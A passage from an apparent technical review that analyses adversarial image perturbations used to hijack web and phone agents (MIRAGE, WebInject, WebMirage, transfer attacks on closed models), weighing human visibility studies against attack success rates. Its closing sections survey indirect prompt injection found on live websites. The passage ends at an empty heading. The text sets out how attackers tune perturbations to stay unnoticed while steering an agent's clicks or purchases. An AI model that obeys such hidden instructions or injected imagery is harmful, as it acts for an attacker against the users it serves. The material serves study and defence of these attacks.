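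Perturbed pictures are also far rarer on the web than in a test. Suppose one product picture in 10,000 is perturbed at 16/255, and a reviewer has the 42% hit rate and 2% false-alarm rate from the M-Attack-V2 test. Among 10,000 pictures, the reviewer would flag about 200 clean ones and have a 42% chance of flagging the perturbed one. A site that followed up every flag would nearly always be checking a clean picture. Reports from many people about the same picture would be more useful. If 1,000 viewers with the same hit and false-alarm rates looked at each picture, the perturbed one would draw about 420 reports and a typical clean one about 20.

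The numbers from these studies are a weaker guide to perturbations that cover an entire page. A white page hides grain less than a photograph does, but it also limits the grain's contrast more. Which effect is stronger depends on the screen and the coarseness of the perturbation. If perturbations that survive the resizing of a screenshot are coarser than the ones in these studies, people could detect them at lower epsilons.

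## Tests of visibility on webpage screenshots

Papers on web agents rarely include a visibility test with human viewers. The most direct one is the user study in *MIRAGE*, where people compared screenshots altered by different attacks, including page-wide noise of the kind WebInject uses. Other researchers have tested phone screens or shop pictures, and many rely on computed scores instead of human viewers.

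### How MIRAGE alters its region

MIRAGE starts from the picture already in the attacker's slot. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into a picture in many small steps. The model converts the existing picture into a compact code. Dai and colleagues then add a limited amount of noise to this code, so the generator runs only the last 30 of its 100 steps. This keeps most of the original layout, and the generator mainly redraws finer detail.

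While the generator removes the noise, the attack repeatedly pastes the unfinished picture into the screenshot, calculates the probability of the target action, and adjusts the code to raise it. A second term in the loss pushes the generator off the smooth path it follows for ordinary pictures, which gives the attack more possibilities to search. If this term is too strong, the picture deteriorates and the model may flag the page as suspicious. The noise in the dark pixels changes along with the code, and the cycle can run five times.

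When Dai and colleagues left out the redrawing and used only the dark-pixel noise, the attack's success rate against an agent based on the LLaVA model fell from 95.7% to 73.6%.

### The vote among 30 people

Each of the 30 participants compared ten pairs of screenshots. Each pair showed one screenshot from MIRAGE and one from a rival attack side by side, and participants picked the one that appeared malicious. Dai and colleagues used five rival attacks with two pairs for each, which gives 60 votes per rival.

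| Rival attack | What it adds to the screenshot | Votes for the rival | Votes for MIRAGE | 95% interval for the rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive attack | A written instruction | 54 | 6 | 80–95% |
| Context ignoring | A written instruction to disregard the earlier ones | 59 | 1 | 91–100% |
| Pop-up | A window with an instruction | 52 | 8 | 76–93% |
| EIA | Text drawn over the page | 58 | 2 | 89–99% |
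| WebInject, rebuilt | Noise across the whole screenshot | 55 | 5 | 82–96% |

The intervals in the last column follow from the votes by Wilson's formula, where p is the observed share, n the number of votes and z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For WebInject, p is 55/60, or 91.7%, and the interval runs from 82% to 96%.

This formula assumes 60 independent votes, but each participant voted twice on every rival. Someone who finds grain suspicious in the first pair will probably find it suspicious in the second. If each person's two votes always agreed, the study would effectively have 30 votes per rival, and the interval for WebInject would widen to 76–97%. Even then, participants clearly found WebInject's screenshots more suspicious than MIRAGE's. The five votes for MIRAGE must have come from three to five people, so 25 to 27 of the 30 participants picked WebInject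 both times.

The small number of screenshots is a bigger problem. All 60 votes on WebInject concern two pairs of screenshots, although the attack tests covered 163 tasks on 137 websites. More participants would make the result for these two pairs more precise, but would reveal little about other pages. MIRAGE's visibility depends heavily on the background, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, so it would be harder to see on pages with dark, detailed pictures.

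The paper also misstates how often participants flagged MIRAGE as malicious. The text gives 8 instances across all trials, but the votes in the table add up to 22 out of 300, or 7.3%. Eight is the highest count in any single comparison, the one with pop-ups, and may have been mistaken for the total. The corrected figure still favours MIRAGE.

### What the votes leave open

Because no pair contained a clean page, MIRAGE could have won either because people couldn't see its changes or because they saw them and found the other screenshot worse.

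The study ranks attacks but doesn't give a detection threshold for any of them. If a viewer picks the more suspicious of two screenshots 91.7% of the time, the two differ by about 1.96 units of d′, but the votes don't show how far either is from a clean page. WebInject could be at 2 and MIRAGE at 0, in which case people would do no better than chance at telling MIRAGE from a clean page. WebInject could equally be at 5 and MIRAGE at 3, in which case people would pick out MIRAGE beside a clean page about 98% of the time.

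Pop-ups are plainly visible, yet participants picked MIRAGE's screenshot over the one with a pop-up in 8 of 60 votes. Some may have guessed, and others may have seen pop-ups as a normal nuisance. Pop-ups therefore scored 87%, and WebInject's 92% is about as high as a visible attack could be expected to score in this test. This suggests that people saw the noise in the rebuilt WebInject, although participants weren't asked what they saw.

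The side-by-side layout probably made the noise easier to see. MIRAGE changes a region of about 300 × 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of a 1280 × 720 screenshot. If both screenshots in a pair showed the same page, participants could compare WebInject's noise with a MIRAGE screenshot that was about 90% clean, whereas ordinary visitors have no clean copy for comparison.

Visibility also depends on how large the screenshots appeared on the monitor. If a screenshot filled half the width of a 27-inch monitor seen from 60 cm, single-pixel grain would have about 22 cycles per degree. By the earlier calculations, noise of 16/255 would then be at the threshold on white but well above it on mid-grey, so participants should have seen it at least in the grey parts of a page.

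It is also unclear which epsilon the vote applies to. Dai and colleagues limit their own noise to 16/255 but state no limit for their version of WebInject. They ran it for 5,000 rounds, twice as many as Wang and colleagues. It hijacked an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL in 59.5% of tasks, compared with 97.0% for the original on different tasks. The rebuilt attack's noise may therefore look different from the original's.

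The version of EIA tested was also partial. It only added text to the screenshot and left out the changes to the page's code, so the 58 votes against it don't show how visible the original EIA would be.

### Faint text that nobody mentioned

*When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested conditions closer to everyday use, though on phone screens instead of webpages. The study assumes that an attacker builds misleading text into an app before release. The text differs from its background by only 12 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. In one example, the text says that sharing is locked and tells the reader to tap "OK", a decoy button the attacker placed where the phone's front camera partly covers the screen. In running apps, agents chose the decoy 67.2% of the time on average.

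In a questionnaire based on screenshots, none of the 195 participants reported noticing the faint text before anyone told them where to look. One passage in the paper gives the number of participants as 186.

A difference of 12 steps would satisfy an epsilon limit of 16/255. On a white background, it gives the text a contrast ratio of 1.1 to 1 by W3C's formula, below the minimum of 4.5 to 1 that W3C recommends for ordinary text. But the same difference is a contrast of 5.5%, about ten times the threshold for seeing moderately coarse patterns. Letters contain such patterns, so people with normal sight could probably see the text if they looked straight at it and knew it was there. Attention therefore explains the result better than the limits of eyesight do.

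In the photograph experiments, people searching for perturbations found 42% of them at 16/255, whereas people here weren't searching and found none at 12 steps. The kinds of change also differed, so the gap between these figures can't measure the effect of searching. Still, the results suggest that a user may overlook a change well above the detection threshold.

The 95% upper limit for zero detections out of 195 is about 1.5%, so an app with 10,000 users could still have as many as 150 who spot the text. The attacker can place faint text in an unused part of the screen, where people seldom look, whereas noise across a whole page lies under everything the visitor reads, so it may be harder to overlook. But anyone who reads the hidden text will immediately know that something is wrong, while noise could pass for poor image quality.

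### Shop pictures and annotators

*AUV-Fusion* (2025) attacks shop recommendation systems that use product pictures. Its user study paired original pictures with altered ones, with 25 pairs from Amazon and 25 from Tradesy, a site for second-hand fashion. After five practice trials, 100 volunteers saw each pair for five seconds, which was meant to match how long shoppers typically look at a product. The paper treats a score close to 0.5 as a sign that people can't tell the pictures apart.

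This design includes the clean originals that the MIRAGE study lacked. It also produces 5,000 answers, so the average would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points if the answers were independent. But an average near 0.5 can hide a few pictures whose changes are obvious. If people always recognised the altered picture in 10% of pairs and guessed in the rest, the score would be 0.55. Anyone who compared one of those easily recognised pictures with its original would catch the attacker. Separate results for each picture would show whether there were any such pictures.

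*MIRAGE: Context-Aware Prompt Injection against Mobile GUI Agents via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes a second attack, which places its content in posts and other material that app users can write. Three annotators rate the altered screenshots on criteria that include how well the addition matches the surrounding font, colour and spacing, and whether they can tell that the screenshot was modified. A language model rates the same images for comparison with the human scores. Three raters can catch crude additions, but they are too few to show what share of users would notice a subtle one.

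*Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) defines a score that would suit webpages well. The "Manipulation Detection Rate" is the share of pages on which a detector, asked to pick the most suspicious of several items, picks the one the attacker altered. The detector always has to choose, so someone who sees nothing unusual would still be right by chance on one page in five if each page had five items. The score is therefore meaningful only relative to the number of items. It also doesn't measure false alarms on clean pages, because it covers only pages that contain an altered item.

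Many other papers rely on an epsilon limit instead of testing whether people can see the changes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, limit the perturbation in their Chameleon attack so that the picture "remains imperceptible to users". *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests a defence, calls perturbations of 8/255 the "imperceptible tier" and those of 64/255 the "perceptible tier". The experiments with photographs don't support the "imperceptible" label, since people detected between 27% and more than 80% of perturbations at 8/255. The customary limit of 16/255 falls between the two tiers.

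The web-shop test in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* shrinks the perturbed product photo to half its width and height, compresses it as a JPEG and enlarges it again, much as a real website might process an upload. Shrinking removes grain that alternates from pixel to pixel. The remaining grain is coarser and, at the same contrast, easier to see. A viewing test should therefore use the picture as the site displays it, which may differ from the file the attacker uploaded.

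### The example pages in WebMirage

Han and colleagues mark the altered product picture with a red box in their example screenshots of a Walmart page. The box makes the examples easy to follow, but a shopper without it would first have to suspect one product among many, which is the hard part of the task. The separate crops also make detection easier, because they show the original next to the altered versions. No full-page example uses 32/255, so readers can't see how the largest perturbation looks in context.

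Han and colleagues could easily turn their screenshots into a test by removing the box and asking people which product picture, if any, was altered. The test would need to include unaltered pages to measure false alarms. On pages with four similar products, people who saw no change but had to choose a picture would be right 25% of the time.

One of Han and colleagues' defence tests supports the earlier suggestion that useful perturbations contain coarser patterns, which people see more easily than single-pixel grain. When they blurred every product picture slightly, with a Gaussian blur of radius 1.0, the attack still succeeded 82.5% of the time, compared with 91.9% without the blur. Such a blur removes nearly all of a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, but leaves over 90% of one that alternates every eight pixels, so the perturbations can't depend on single-pixel grain alone.

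### Why the usual scores are poor substitutes

Computed scores are cheap and repeatable. The oldest of the common ones, peak signal-to-noise ratio or PSNR, is based on the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes to all colour values:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher value means a smaller change. If every value changes by the full epsilon, the MSE is epsilon squared, so PSNR depends only on epsilon, not on the pattern of the changes. It is then 36.1 decibels at 4/255, 30.1 at 8/255 and 24.0 at 16/255.

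When only part of an image changes, PSNR rises because the untouched pixels lower the average error. A 16-step change to a picture that fills 2% of a page gives 24.0 decibels for the picture alone but 41.0 for the whole page. A fainter change of 4 steps across the whole page scores worse, at 36.1 decibels. A black square of 10 × 10 pixels on a white 1280 × 720 page is easy to see, but its score of 39.6 decibels is also better than that of the faint page-wide change.

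Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two images in small windows. For each window, it uses the average brightness μ, the variance σ² and the covariance σₓᵧ, which measures how closely the two patterns vary together:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

On the 0-to-255 scale, the constants C₁ and C₂ are usually 6.5 and 58.5. Identical images score 1. The formula partly reflects masking. If half the pixels darken by 16 steps in a fine checkerboard, SSIM falls to about 0.48 on plain white but only to about 0.98 on a texture whose brightness has a standard deviation of 40.

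In *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images*, Akan, Akbas and Yarman Vural (2021) use total variation to keep perturbations smooth. This is the roughness score that Dai and colleagues also reported. Akan and colleagues calculate it by squaring the difference between each pixel and its neighbours to the right and below, adding up the squares and dividing by the number of colour values.

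SSIM and total variation can both rank patterns in the wrong order of visibility. The table compares three ways of lowering half the pixels on a white page by 16 steps. The second column is based on the earlier threshold calculations, for a 27-inch 4K monitor viewed from 60 cm with one image pixel per screen pixel. Total variation is calculated on a 0-to-1 scale and multiplied by 100.

| Pattern | Likely to be visible? | PSNR | SSIM | Total variation |
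|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of single pixels | No | 27.1 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Checkerboard of 8 × 8 blocks | Yes | 27.1 | about 0.6 | 0.10 |
| Left half white, right half pale grey | Yes, at the edge | 27.1 | 0.999 | below 0.01 |

PSNR is the same for all three patterns. SSIM and total variation give the worst score to the fine checkerboard, the only one people probably can't see. Neither formula includes the screen or viewing distance, so the scores stay the same when a viewer leans in and the grain becomes visible.

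Another weakness of total variation as a measure of stealth is that it describes a single image, so a page full of text scores high even before an attack. Dai and colleagues give no value for the clean pages, so readers can't tell how much of each score comes from the attack.

LPIPS comes closer to human judgement because its designers fitted it to people's answers about which of two distorted image patches looked more like an original. The score adds up weighted differences between the neural network's features for the two images:

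LPIPS = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,ᵥ ‖wₗ ⊙ (fₗ(x)ₕᵥ − fₗ(y)ₕᵥ)‖²

Here f denotes the features of images x and y, scaled to a standard length, at each layer l and position (h, v). The weights w come from the human answers, and ⊙ multiplies each feature by its own weight. Dividing by the layer's height H and width W averages the score over the image.

This averaging, which favours the pop-up over the rebuilt WebInject, also affects how to read MIRAGE's own score of 6.8 (in hundredths). Dai and colleagues don't say whether they calculated LPIPS over the whole screenshot or only the altered region. If they used the whole screenshot, nearly all of the 6.8 must come from the tenth of the image that changed. The average there would be about 70, far above WebInject's 27.5, and the overall score would be low because the altered region is small, not because the change is faint. If they used only the altered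 region, the score can't be compared with a page-wide one.

The votes don't follow the LPIPS scores closely either. WebInject has the worst LPIPS score, but participants voted slightly more often against EIA, which scored 20.9. With so few screenshots, the difference in votes could be chance. Comparing the two versions of MIRAGE is more useful. The version without redrawing scored 6.0 and the full version 6.8, so redrawing made little difference to LPIPS, although it replaces the detail of the whole region.

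Researchers have long questioned whether numerical distance reflects what people see. Zhang and colleagues, who present AdvJND, cite Fezza and colleagues for the view that norms such as L-infinity don't correlate with human judgement. Papers also sometimes use perceptual terms for things other than human perception. The "just noticeable difference" in the title of Akan and colleagues' paper is the smallest distortion at which their procedure makes a model change its answer, whether or not a person would notice it.

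Colour-difference formulas deal with another gap in epsilon, which treats red, green and blue alike. CIELAB is a colour scale designed so that equal distances look roughly equally large. It describes a colour by its lightness L, its position between green and red a, and its position between blue and yellow b. The basic measure of difference is the distance between two colours:

ΔE = √((ΔL)² + (Δa)² + (Δb)²)

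For large patches side by side, people often take a difference of about 2 as just noticeable. Lowering white by 16 steps gives the following results:

| Values lowered by 16 | Colour difference ΔE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue | 5.6 | 24.0 |
| Red only | 5.6 | 28.8 |
| Green only | 10.7 | 28.8 |
| Blue only | 8.1 | 28.8 |

All four changes have the same epsilon. Lowering only green is a smaller change than lowering all three values when measured by PSNR, but nearly twice as large when measured by CIELAB, because it tints the page instead of just darkening it. An attack that limited ΔE instead of epsilon could avoid the most conspicuous tints. It would still need a separate limit for patterns, since the ΔE formula compares two patches of uniform color. Alternating yellowish and white pixels can have a large ΔE and still blend into an even tint on a 4K monitor.

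## How attack success changes with epsilon

A stealthy attack needs an epsilon small enough that viewers miss the change but large enough that the agent reacts to it. Researchers test how large it must be by running the same attack at several values of epsilon and recording the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent takes the action the attacker chose.

### What the attacker's search maximises

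Wang and colleagues express the search behind WebInject as an optimisation problem. Slightly rearranged, it is:

maximise over δ: Σ log Pr(a | p, r(M(I + δ)), H)

subject to: ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

I stands for the pixels the browser draws, M for the monitor's colour conversion, r for the resizing, p for the user's instruction and H for the list of earlier actions. Pr is the probability that the model outputs the attacker's action a, and the sum runs over the instructions, monitors and invented histories described earlier. A second condition, omitted here, keeps δ at zero outside the area common to all the monitors.

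The logarithm makes the search concentrate on the cases with low probabilities, because raising one probability from 1% to 2% improves the sum as much as raising another from 50% to 100%.

The model produces an action as a short text made of pieces called tokens, and the action's probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. A ten-token action has a probability of 35% if each token has a probability of 90%, and 90% if each token has a probability of 99%. For the action to be likely, the perturbation therefore has to make every token nearly certain.

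Epsilon only limits the size of the perturbation. Any perturbation within 8/255 is also within 16/255, so a perfect search could never do worse with the larger limit. Real searches are imperfect, so a success curve reflects the quality of the search as well as the size of the change. For example, Han and colleagues first targeted the model's entire answer, including reasoning that the agent's software discards. When they targeted only the tokens that determine the click, the average target shrank from 88 tokens to 9.5, and success rose from 70.4% to 91.9% with the limit still at 16/255.

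### WebInject's results on whole pages

Wang and colleagues tested five open models, the largest with 11 billion parameters. They used 212 pages saved from real websites and 500 written by GPT-4-Turbo, and split each group into five datasets covering blogs, shops, education, healthcare and portfolios. The attack usually aimed to make the model click a randomly chosen point, and it counted as a success only if the model gave exactly that click.

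At an epsilon of 16/255, the average attack success rate ranged from 96.3% for Phi-4 to 97.5% for UI-TARS. The separate results for Phi-4 average 97.3%, so 96.3% may be a misprint. Attacks succeeded slightly more often on generated pages (99.1% on average) than on real ones (95.3%). Attacks on Phi-4 that targeted other actions, such as scrolling or typing a harmful search query, succeeded in 97.6% to 99.3% of trials on generated blogs.

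These conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the model's parameters and the monitor and computed each perturbation for the specific page, instruction and action in that trial. Success fell to between 87.1% and 95.9% across the datasets when another model reworded the user's instruction. Adding more target monitors also lowered success slightly.

Wang and colleagues also raised the limit from 4/255 to 32/255, and success rose to nearly 100%. It was already about 97% at 16/255, so an attacker with this much knowledge could gain only three or four percentage points by going higher. Any substantial drop in success must occur below 16/255.

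A typical pixel may also change by less than the limit. At each step, WebInject changes each pixel value in proportion to its gradient, whereas many attacks change every value by the same amount. Values with little influence on the model may therefore change by much less than the limit.

### Why perturbations computed on screenshots failed

Perturbations computed on the screenshot and copied onto the page had a success rate of zero against all five models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's colour profile.

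Suppose a colour profile turns a value of 200 into 190 and 216 into 203. A change of 16 steps on the page then becomes a change of 13 in the screenshot. Profiles can also mix the three colours, so a change in red alone slightly shifts green and blue. The model therefore receives a different pattern from the one the attacker computed.

Wang and colleagues trained the networks that imitate this conversion on 16,240 pairs of images for each monitor. They added random perturbations so that the networks would learn how the conversion affects small changes. They used three real monitors and simulated two more from published colour profiles.

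A success rate of exactly zero is surprising, because other perturbations survive rougher treatment in the blur and compression tests below. The strict criterion, which counted a click one pixel away from the target as a failure, may explain part of it. The obstacle also depends on how the agent takes its screenshots, since an agent that captures the page before the colour conversion would receive the attacker's values unchanged.

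The conversion also affects visibility, because WebInject limits the change to the page's pixel values before conversion. The change on the screen can be somewhat larger or smaller than epsilon, and it can differ between two monitors showing the same page.

### WebMirage's results with a single picture

Han and colleagues tested WebMirage on 1,710 tasks from 13 public websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Care.com, and on 540 tasks from VisualWebArena's online shop. They kept only tasks that the agent had completed on the clean page by choosing an item other than the attack's target, so every successful attack changed the agent's choice. To count as a success, an attack also had to result in the browser carrying out the click.

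At an epsilon of 16/255, attacks succeeded 91.9% of the time on average, ranging from 85.4% to 96.2% across four agent set-ups. With the agent SeeAct, 90.0% of attacks got the click and 86.9% went on to complete the purchase, booking or selection. Most of the runs that stopped after the click ran into a login page, a pop-up or a loading error, and agents seldom reconsidered their choice.

Han and colleagues then varied epsilon on the shopping tasks. In a separate test, they varied how much of the screenshot the picture filled. The last column gives the number of successful attacks per failure, which makes differences between success rates near 100% easier to see.

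| Epsilon | Size of the picture | Attack success | Successes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | As on the shopping pages | 73.2% | 2.7 |
| 16/255 | As on the shopping pages | 93.8% | 15 |
| 32/255 | As on the shopping pages | 98.9% | 90 |
| 16/255 | 2% of the screenshot | 62.8% | 1.7 |
| 16/255 | 5% of the screenshot | 85.3% | 5.8 |
| 16/255 | 10% of the screenshot | 97.4% | 37 |

Halving epsilon from 16/255 to 8/255 raised the attack's failure rate from 6.2% to 26.8%, but the agent still chose the wrong product almost three times in four.

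The epsilon results apply to page arrangements that the search had already used. On shopping pages with new arrangements, success at 16/255 fell only from 93.8% to 91.0%. In a stricter test, which changed the neighbouring products and moved the picture to three different positions, success fell to 80.0%. Such changes might reduce success more for a fainter perturbation, because it succeeds by a smaller margin to begin with.

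### How a larger area can replace a larger epsilon

A simple approximation explains why the size of the picture matters so much. Let g be the gradient of the target action's log-probability, with one entry for each colour value the attacker may change. For small changes, the attacker gains most by moving every value by the full epsilon in its favourable direction, which gives:

gain ≈ ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

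If the gradients are of similar size, the gain is proportional to epsilon multiplied by the number of pixel values changed. A picture that fills 10% of the screenshot could therefore work as well at an epsilon of about 3/255 as one that fills 2% at 16/255.

The table partly fits the rule. The first doubling of epsilon multiplied the successes per failure by about 5.5, and the second by about 6. Doubling the area from 5% to 10% multiplied them by about 6.5, but increasing it from 2% to 5% multiplied them by only 3.4. The approximation also doesn't account for a larger picture showing the agent more of the product itself.

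Small thumbnails therefore give some protection. On Care.com, where listings are dense and photographs small, average attack success with SeeAct was 74.0%, compared with 93.8% on the shopping sites. Han and colleagues suggest that the agent also relies less on the picture on Care.com, because people looking for a babysitter often ask for experience or other qualities that a photograph does not show.

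A marketplace usually sets the size of a seller's thumbnail, so the seller can't freely compensate for a lower epsilon by changing a larger area, as someone who controls the whole page can. Spreading a fainter change over a larger area would often make it harder to notice, since visibility depends strongly on contrast, but it would also put the change on blank parts of the page, where nothing masks it.

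### Compression, blur and noise

Websites often process the pictures that users upload, and a defender can do this deliberately as a defense. Han and colleagues applied several treatments to every product picture on the page, with epsilon fixed at 16/255. They also checked how many tasks the agent still completed correctly without an attack.

| Treatment | Attack success | Correct without an attack |
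|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Blur with a radius of 1.0 | 82.5% | 100% |
| Random noise up to 8/255 | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| Random noise up to 16/255 | 45.7% | 58.5% |

JPEG compression describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. With the standard brightness settings at quality 75, this step ranges from about 5 for some coarse patterns to about 60 for the finest. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 16 brightness levels gives each pattern a typical strength of 16. In a smooth area, compression would round most of the fine patterns to zero and keep many of the coarse ones. With changes of 4 levels, it would also remove many coarse patterns, so compression should weaken faint perturbations most.

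Attacks at 16/255 succeeded 75.2% of the time with compression, about the same as attacks at 8/255 without it (73.2%). The figures come from different sets of tasks, but they suggest that ordinary compression reduces attack success about as much as halving epsilon. The attacker could respond by using a larger epsilon, which makes the changes easier to see, or by including compression in the search. Blur favours coarser patterns, which are also easier to see.

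Strong noise makes the agent fail many ordinary tasks, and it would force a shop to either show customers visibly noisy pictures or add the noise only to the agent's copy.

Han and colleagues tested three defences that don't alter the images: one looks for injected text, one checks image captions for consistency and one judges the risk of each action. These defences had little effect, and attack success stayed between 86.5% and 91.9%. Giving every item on the page a random label cut attack success from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agents then completed only 15.9% of ordinary shopping tasks.

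### Models the attacker cannot inspect

WebInject and WebMirage both require white-box access, which an attacker doesn't have for the closed models behind many commercial agents. Attackers usually get around this by computing a perturbation on an open model and hoping that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a different model.

WebMirage's perturbations transferred well only between closely related models. They succeeded 81.2% to 93.5% of the time when the new model was a later version or a variant of the original, but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time when it came from another family. Even when the attack failed, the attacker's action became more probable. Its average negative log-probability, which is lower for more likely actions, fell by 31.6% to 70.0%. A larger epsilon might make more of these attacks succeed, though Han and colleagues did not test this. Wang and colleagues left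 out closed models because a good attack on them usually needs several open models at once, which they lacked the resources to run.

Researchers who target closed models often attack the image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the rest of the model. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on three open encoders to make a closed model describe one photograph as if it were another. An attack succeeded if GPT-4o scored the model's descriptions of the altered photograph and the other photograph as more than 0.5 similar.

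At 16/255, success was 44.5% with GPT-5.4, 50.8% with Gemini 3 Flash and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.6. In a smaller test with 100 pairs of photographs, average success across these three models was 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. This curve is much steeper than WebMirage's at the low end. Reducing epsilon lowers success far more when the attacker can't inspect the model.

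Better attack methods succeed more often at the same epsilon. On GPT-5.4 with a limit of 16/255, the older AttackVLM never succeeded, while M-Attack succeeded 23.4% of the time, M-Attack-V2 37.9% and the new method 44.5%. An epsilon too small for current attacks may therefore be large enough for later ones.

Part of the improvement came from a filter that weakens fine detail in the gradient before each step. The filter raised average success across six models from 62.8% to 69.0%. The filtered search probably produces coarser perturbations, in which case some of the gain comes from changes that people can detect more easily.

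Yuan and colleagues tested descriptions of photographs, not web agents, and say their method is not designed for screenshots full of text. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) came closer to web use in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. They attacked six production models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a standard method and usually a limit of 8/255. In one test, they gave ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's commercial browser agent, a screenshot of Amazon search results for smart watches in which they had replaced only one product's picture. The new picture was a photograph of a candy watch, perturbed to look like an Apple Watch to the model. Atlas recommended the candy watch as "more premium", though this is a single example and the agent only gave advice.

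In another case, a perturbation of 4/255 was enough to stop most of the six models from preferring an Apple Watch to a cheaper Samsung. The perturbation made the Apple picture resemble a toy.

Text in an image makes attacks harder. Zhang and colleagues raised the limit to 32/255 for medicine boxes with prominent lettering because models read the words well. In screenshots of news articles, altering only the photograph failed on every model they tested, but altering the whole screenshot, including the text, succeeded on some. Most webpages contain a lot of text, so results for plain photographs probably underestimate the epsilon that an attack on a whole page would need to succeed against a closed model.

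Two other papers used similar limits on older closed models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports success rates of up to 20% on GPT-4o and Gemini at 16/255. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) attacks shopping and phone agents with a limit of 8/255, and its targets include GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

An attacker has to choose epsilon before the search begins, because weakening a finished perturbation can ruin it. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) reduced a perturbation that worked at 16/255 to 8/255, either by halving every change or by capping every change at 8/255, and neither method preserved the attack's effect. Training the attack for 8/255 from the start gave 22.1% success.

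### If people notice changes above 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255

*Visual Inception* (2026) is unusual in reporting both success and stealth. Its attack targets shopping recommenders that store images in memory and use them in later decisions. Raising epsilon from 4/255 to 8/255 increased the success rate by 21 percentage points and lowered the stealth score by 0.3, from 4.5 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. Doubling epsilon again to 16/255 added only 7 percentage points of success and lowered the stealth score by another 0.8, to 3.4.

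| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebMirage by Han and colleagues, open models | – | 73.2% | 93.8% | 98.9% |
| *Visual Inception*, shopping recommenders | 61.2% | 82.3% | 89.7% | – |
| Yuan and colleagues, closed models describing photographs | 4.0% | 28.3% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

If viewers don't notice pixel changes of up to 16/255, an attacker with white-box access can stay hidden with almost no loss in success rate, and one who targets closed models still succeeds with more than half of the images.

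The two attacks would differ more clearly at a visibility limit of 8/255. WebMirage would still succeed in about three-quarters of shopping tasks, while the attack on closed models would succeed in a little over a quarter of cases.

At 4/255, the average success rate of the attack on closed models is close to zero. Han and colleagues did not test WebMirage at this limit. If each halving of epsilon continued to divide the odds of success by 5 or 6, WebMirage would succeed about a third of the time, but that is an extrapolation from three points. *Visual Inception* reports a higher success rate, 61.2%, so a limit of 4/255 would not stop every attack on an agent.

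A low average success rate protects users less than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers can test their pictures on a model privately and use only those that work. If each picture had a 4% chance of success and the chances were independent, 25 attempts would produce at least one success 64% of the time. With a 28% chance, five attempts would do so about 81% of the time. A smaller epsilon mainly means that the attacker needs more computing time and has fewer pictures to choose from, which a seller who needs only one working product photograph may find acceptable.

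## How attackers on the live web hide instructions from people

Researchers tested the perturbation attacks described so far on saved pages, in mock shops, or on live sites that they altered in their own browsers. On public websites, security researchers have found thousands of pages with written instructions for AI systems, a practice known as indirect prompt injection. Most of these instructions are hidden from people, usually because the text never appears on the screen, so it doesn't appear in an agent's screenshot either.

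### What the surveys searched

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that records 2 to 3 billion webpages a month, for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches came from articles about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to pick out text that didn't fit its page, and people checked the results. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses through AI assistants, instructions meant to keep AI systems away, and some attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no counts, so the increase could be a few cases or thousands.

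Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues give the most detailed figures in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases, and added pages from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers. After checking the matches, they were left with 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In Common Crawl, about 8 pages in a million contained an injection.

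Three security companies have published examples from live sites. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, classifies the injections that the company detected. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten cases that Forcepoint found. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* examines two campaigns. All three companies sell protection against such attacks. Their examples overlap. For instance, Unit 42 and Sewani both list a page with instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal.

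| Survey | Material | Search method | Injections in plain view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Common Crawl, several monthly archives | Phrases, then Gemini, then people | No figure |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses, plus two scanning services | Phrases, then manual checks | 236 of 15,387 |
| Unit 42 | The company's own detections | No details | 37.8% |
| Sewani | Live sites that Forcepoint's systems flagged | Four trigger phrases, then analysis | 1 of 10 |
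| Zscaler | Two campaigns | No details | None |

The two larger sets of figures differ on how common hiding is. Khodayari and colleagues found only 1.5% of injections in plain view, partly because their total includes thousands that browsers never display. Among the injections in ordinary page text whose visibility they could judge, 8% were in plain view. Unit 42 found a much higher share in plain view, perhaps because it used a different collection of sites. Its visible examples include text in page footers, which visitors can see but seldom read.

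### Text that never reaches the screen

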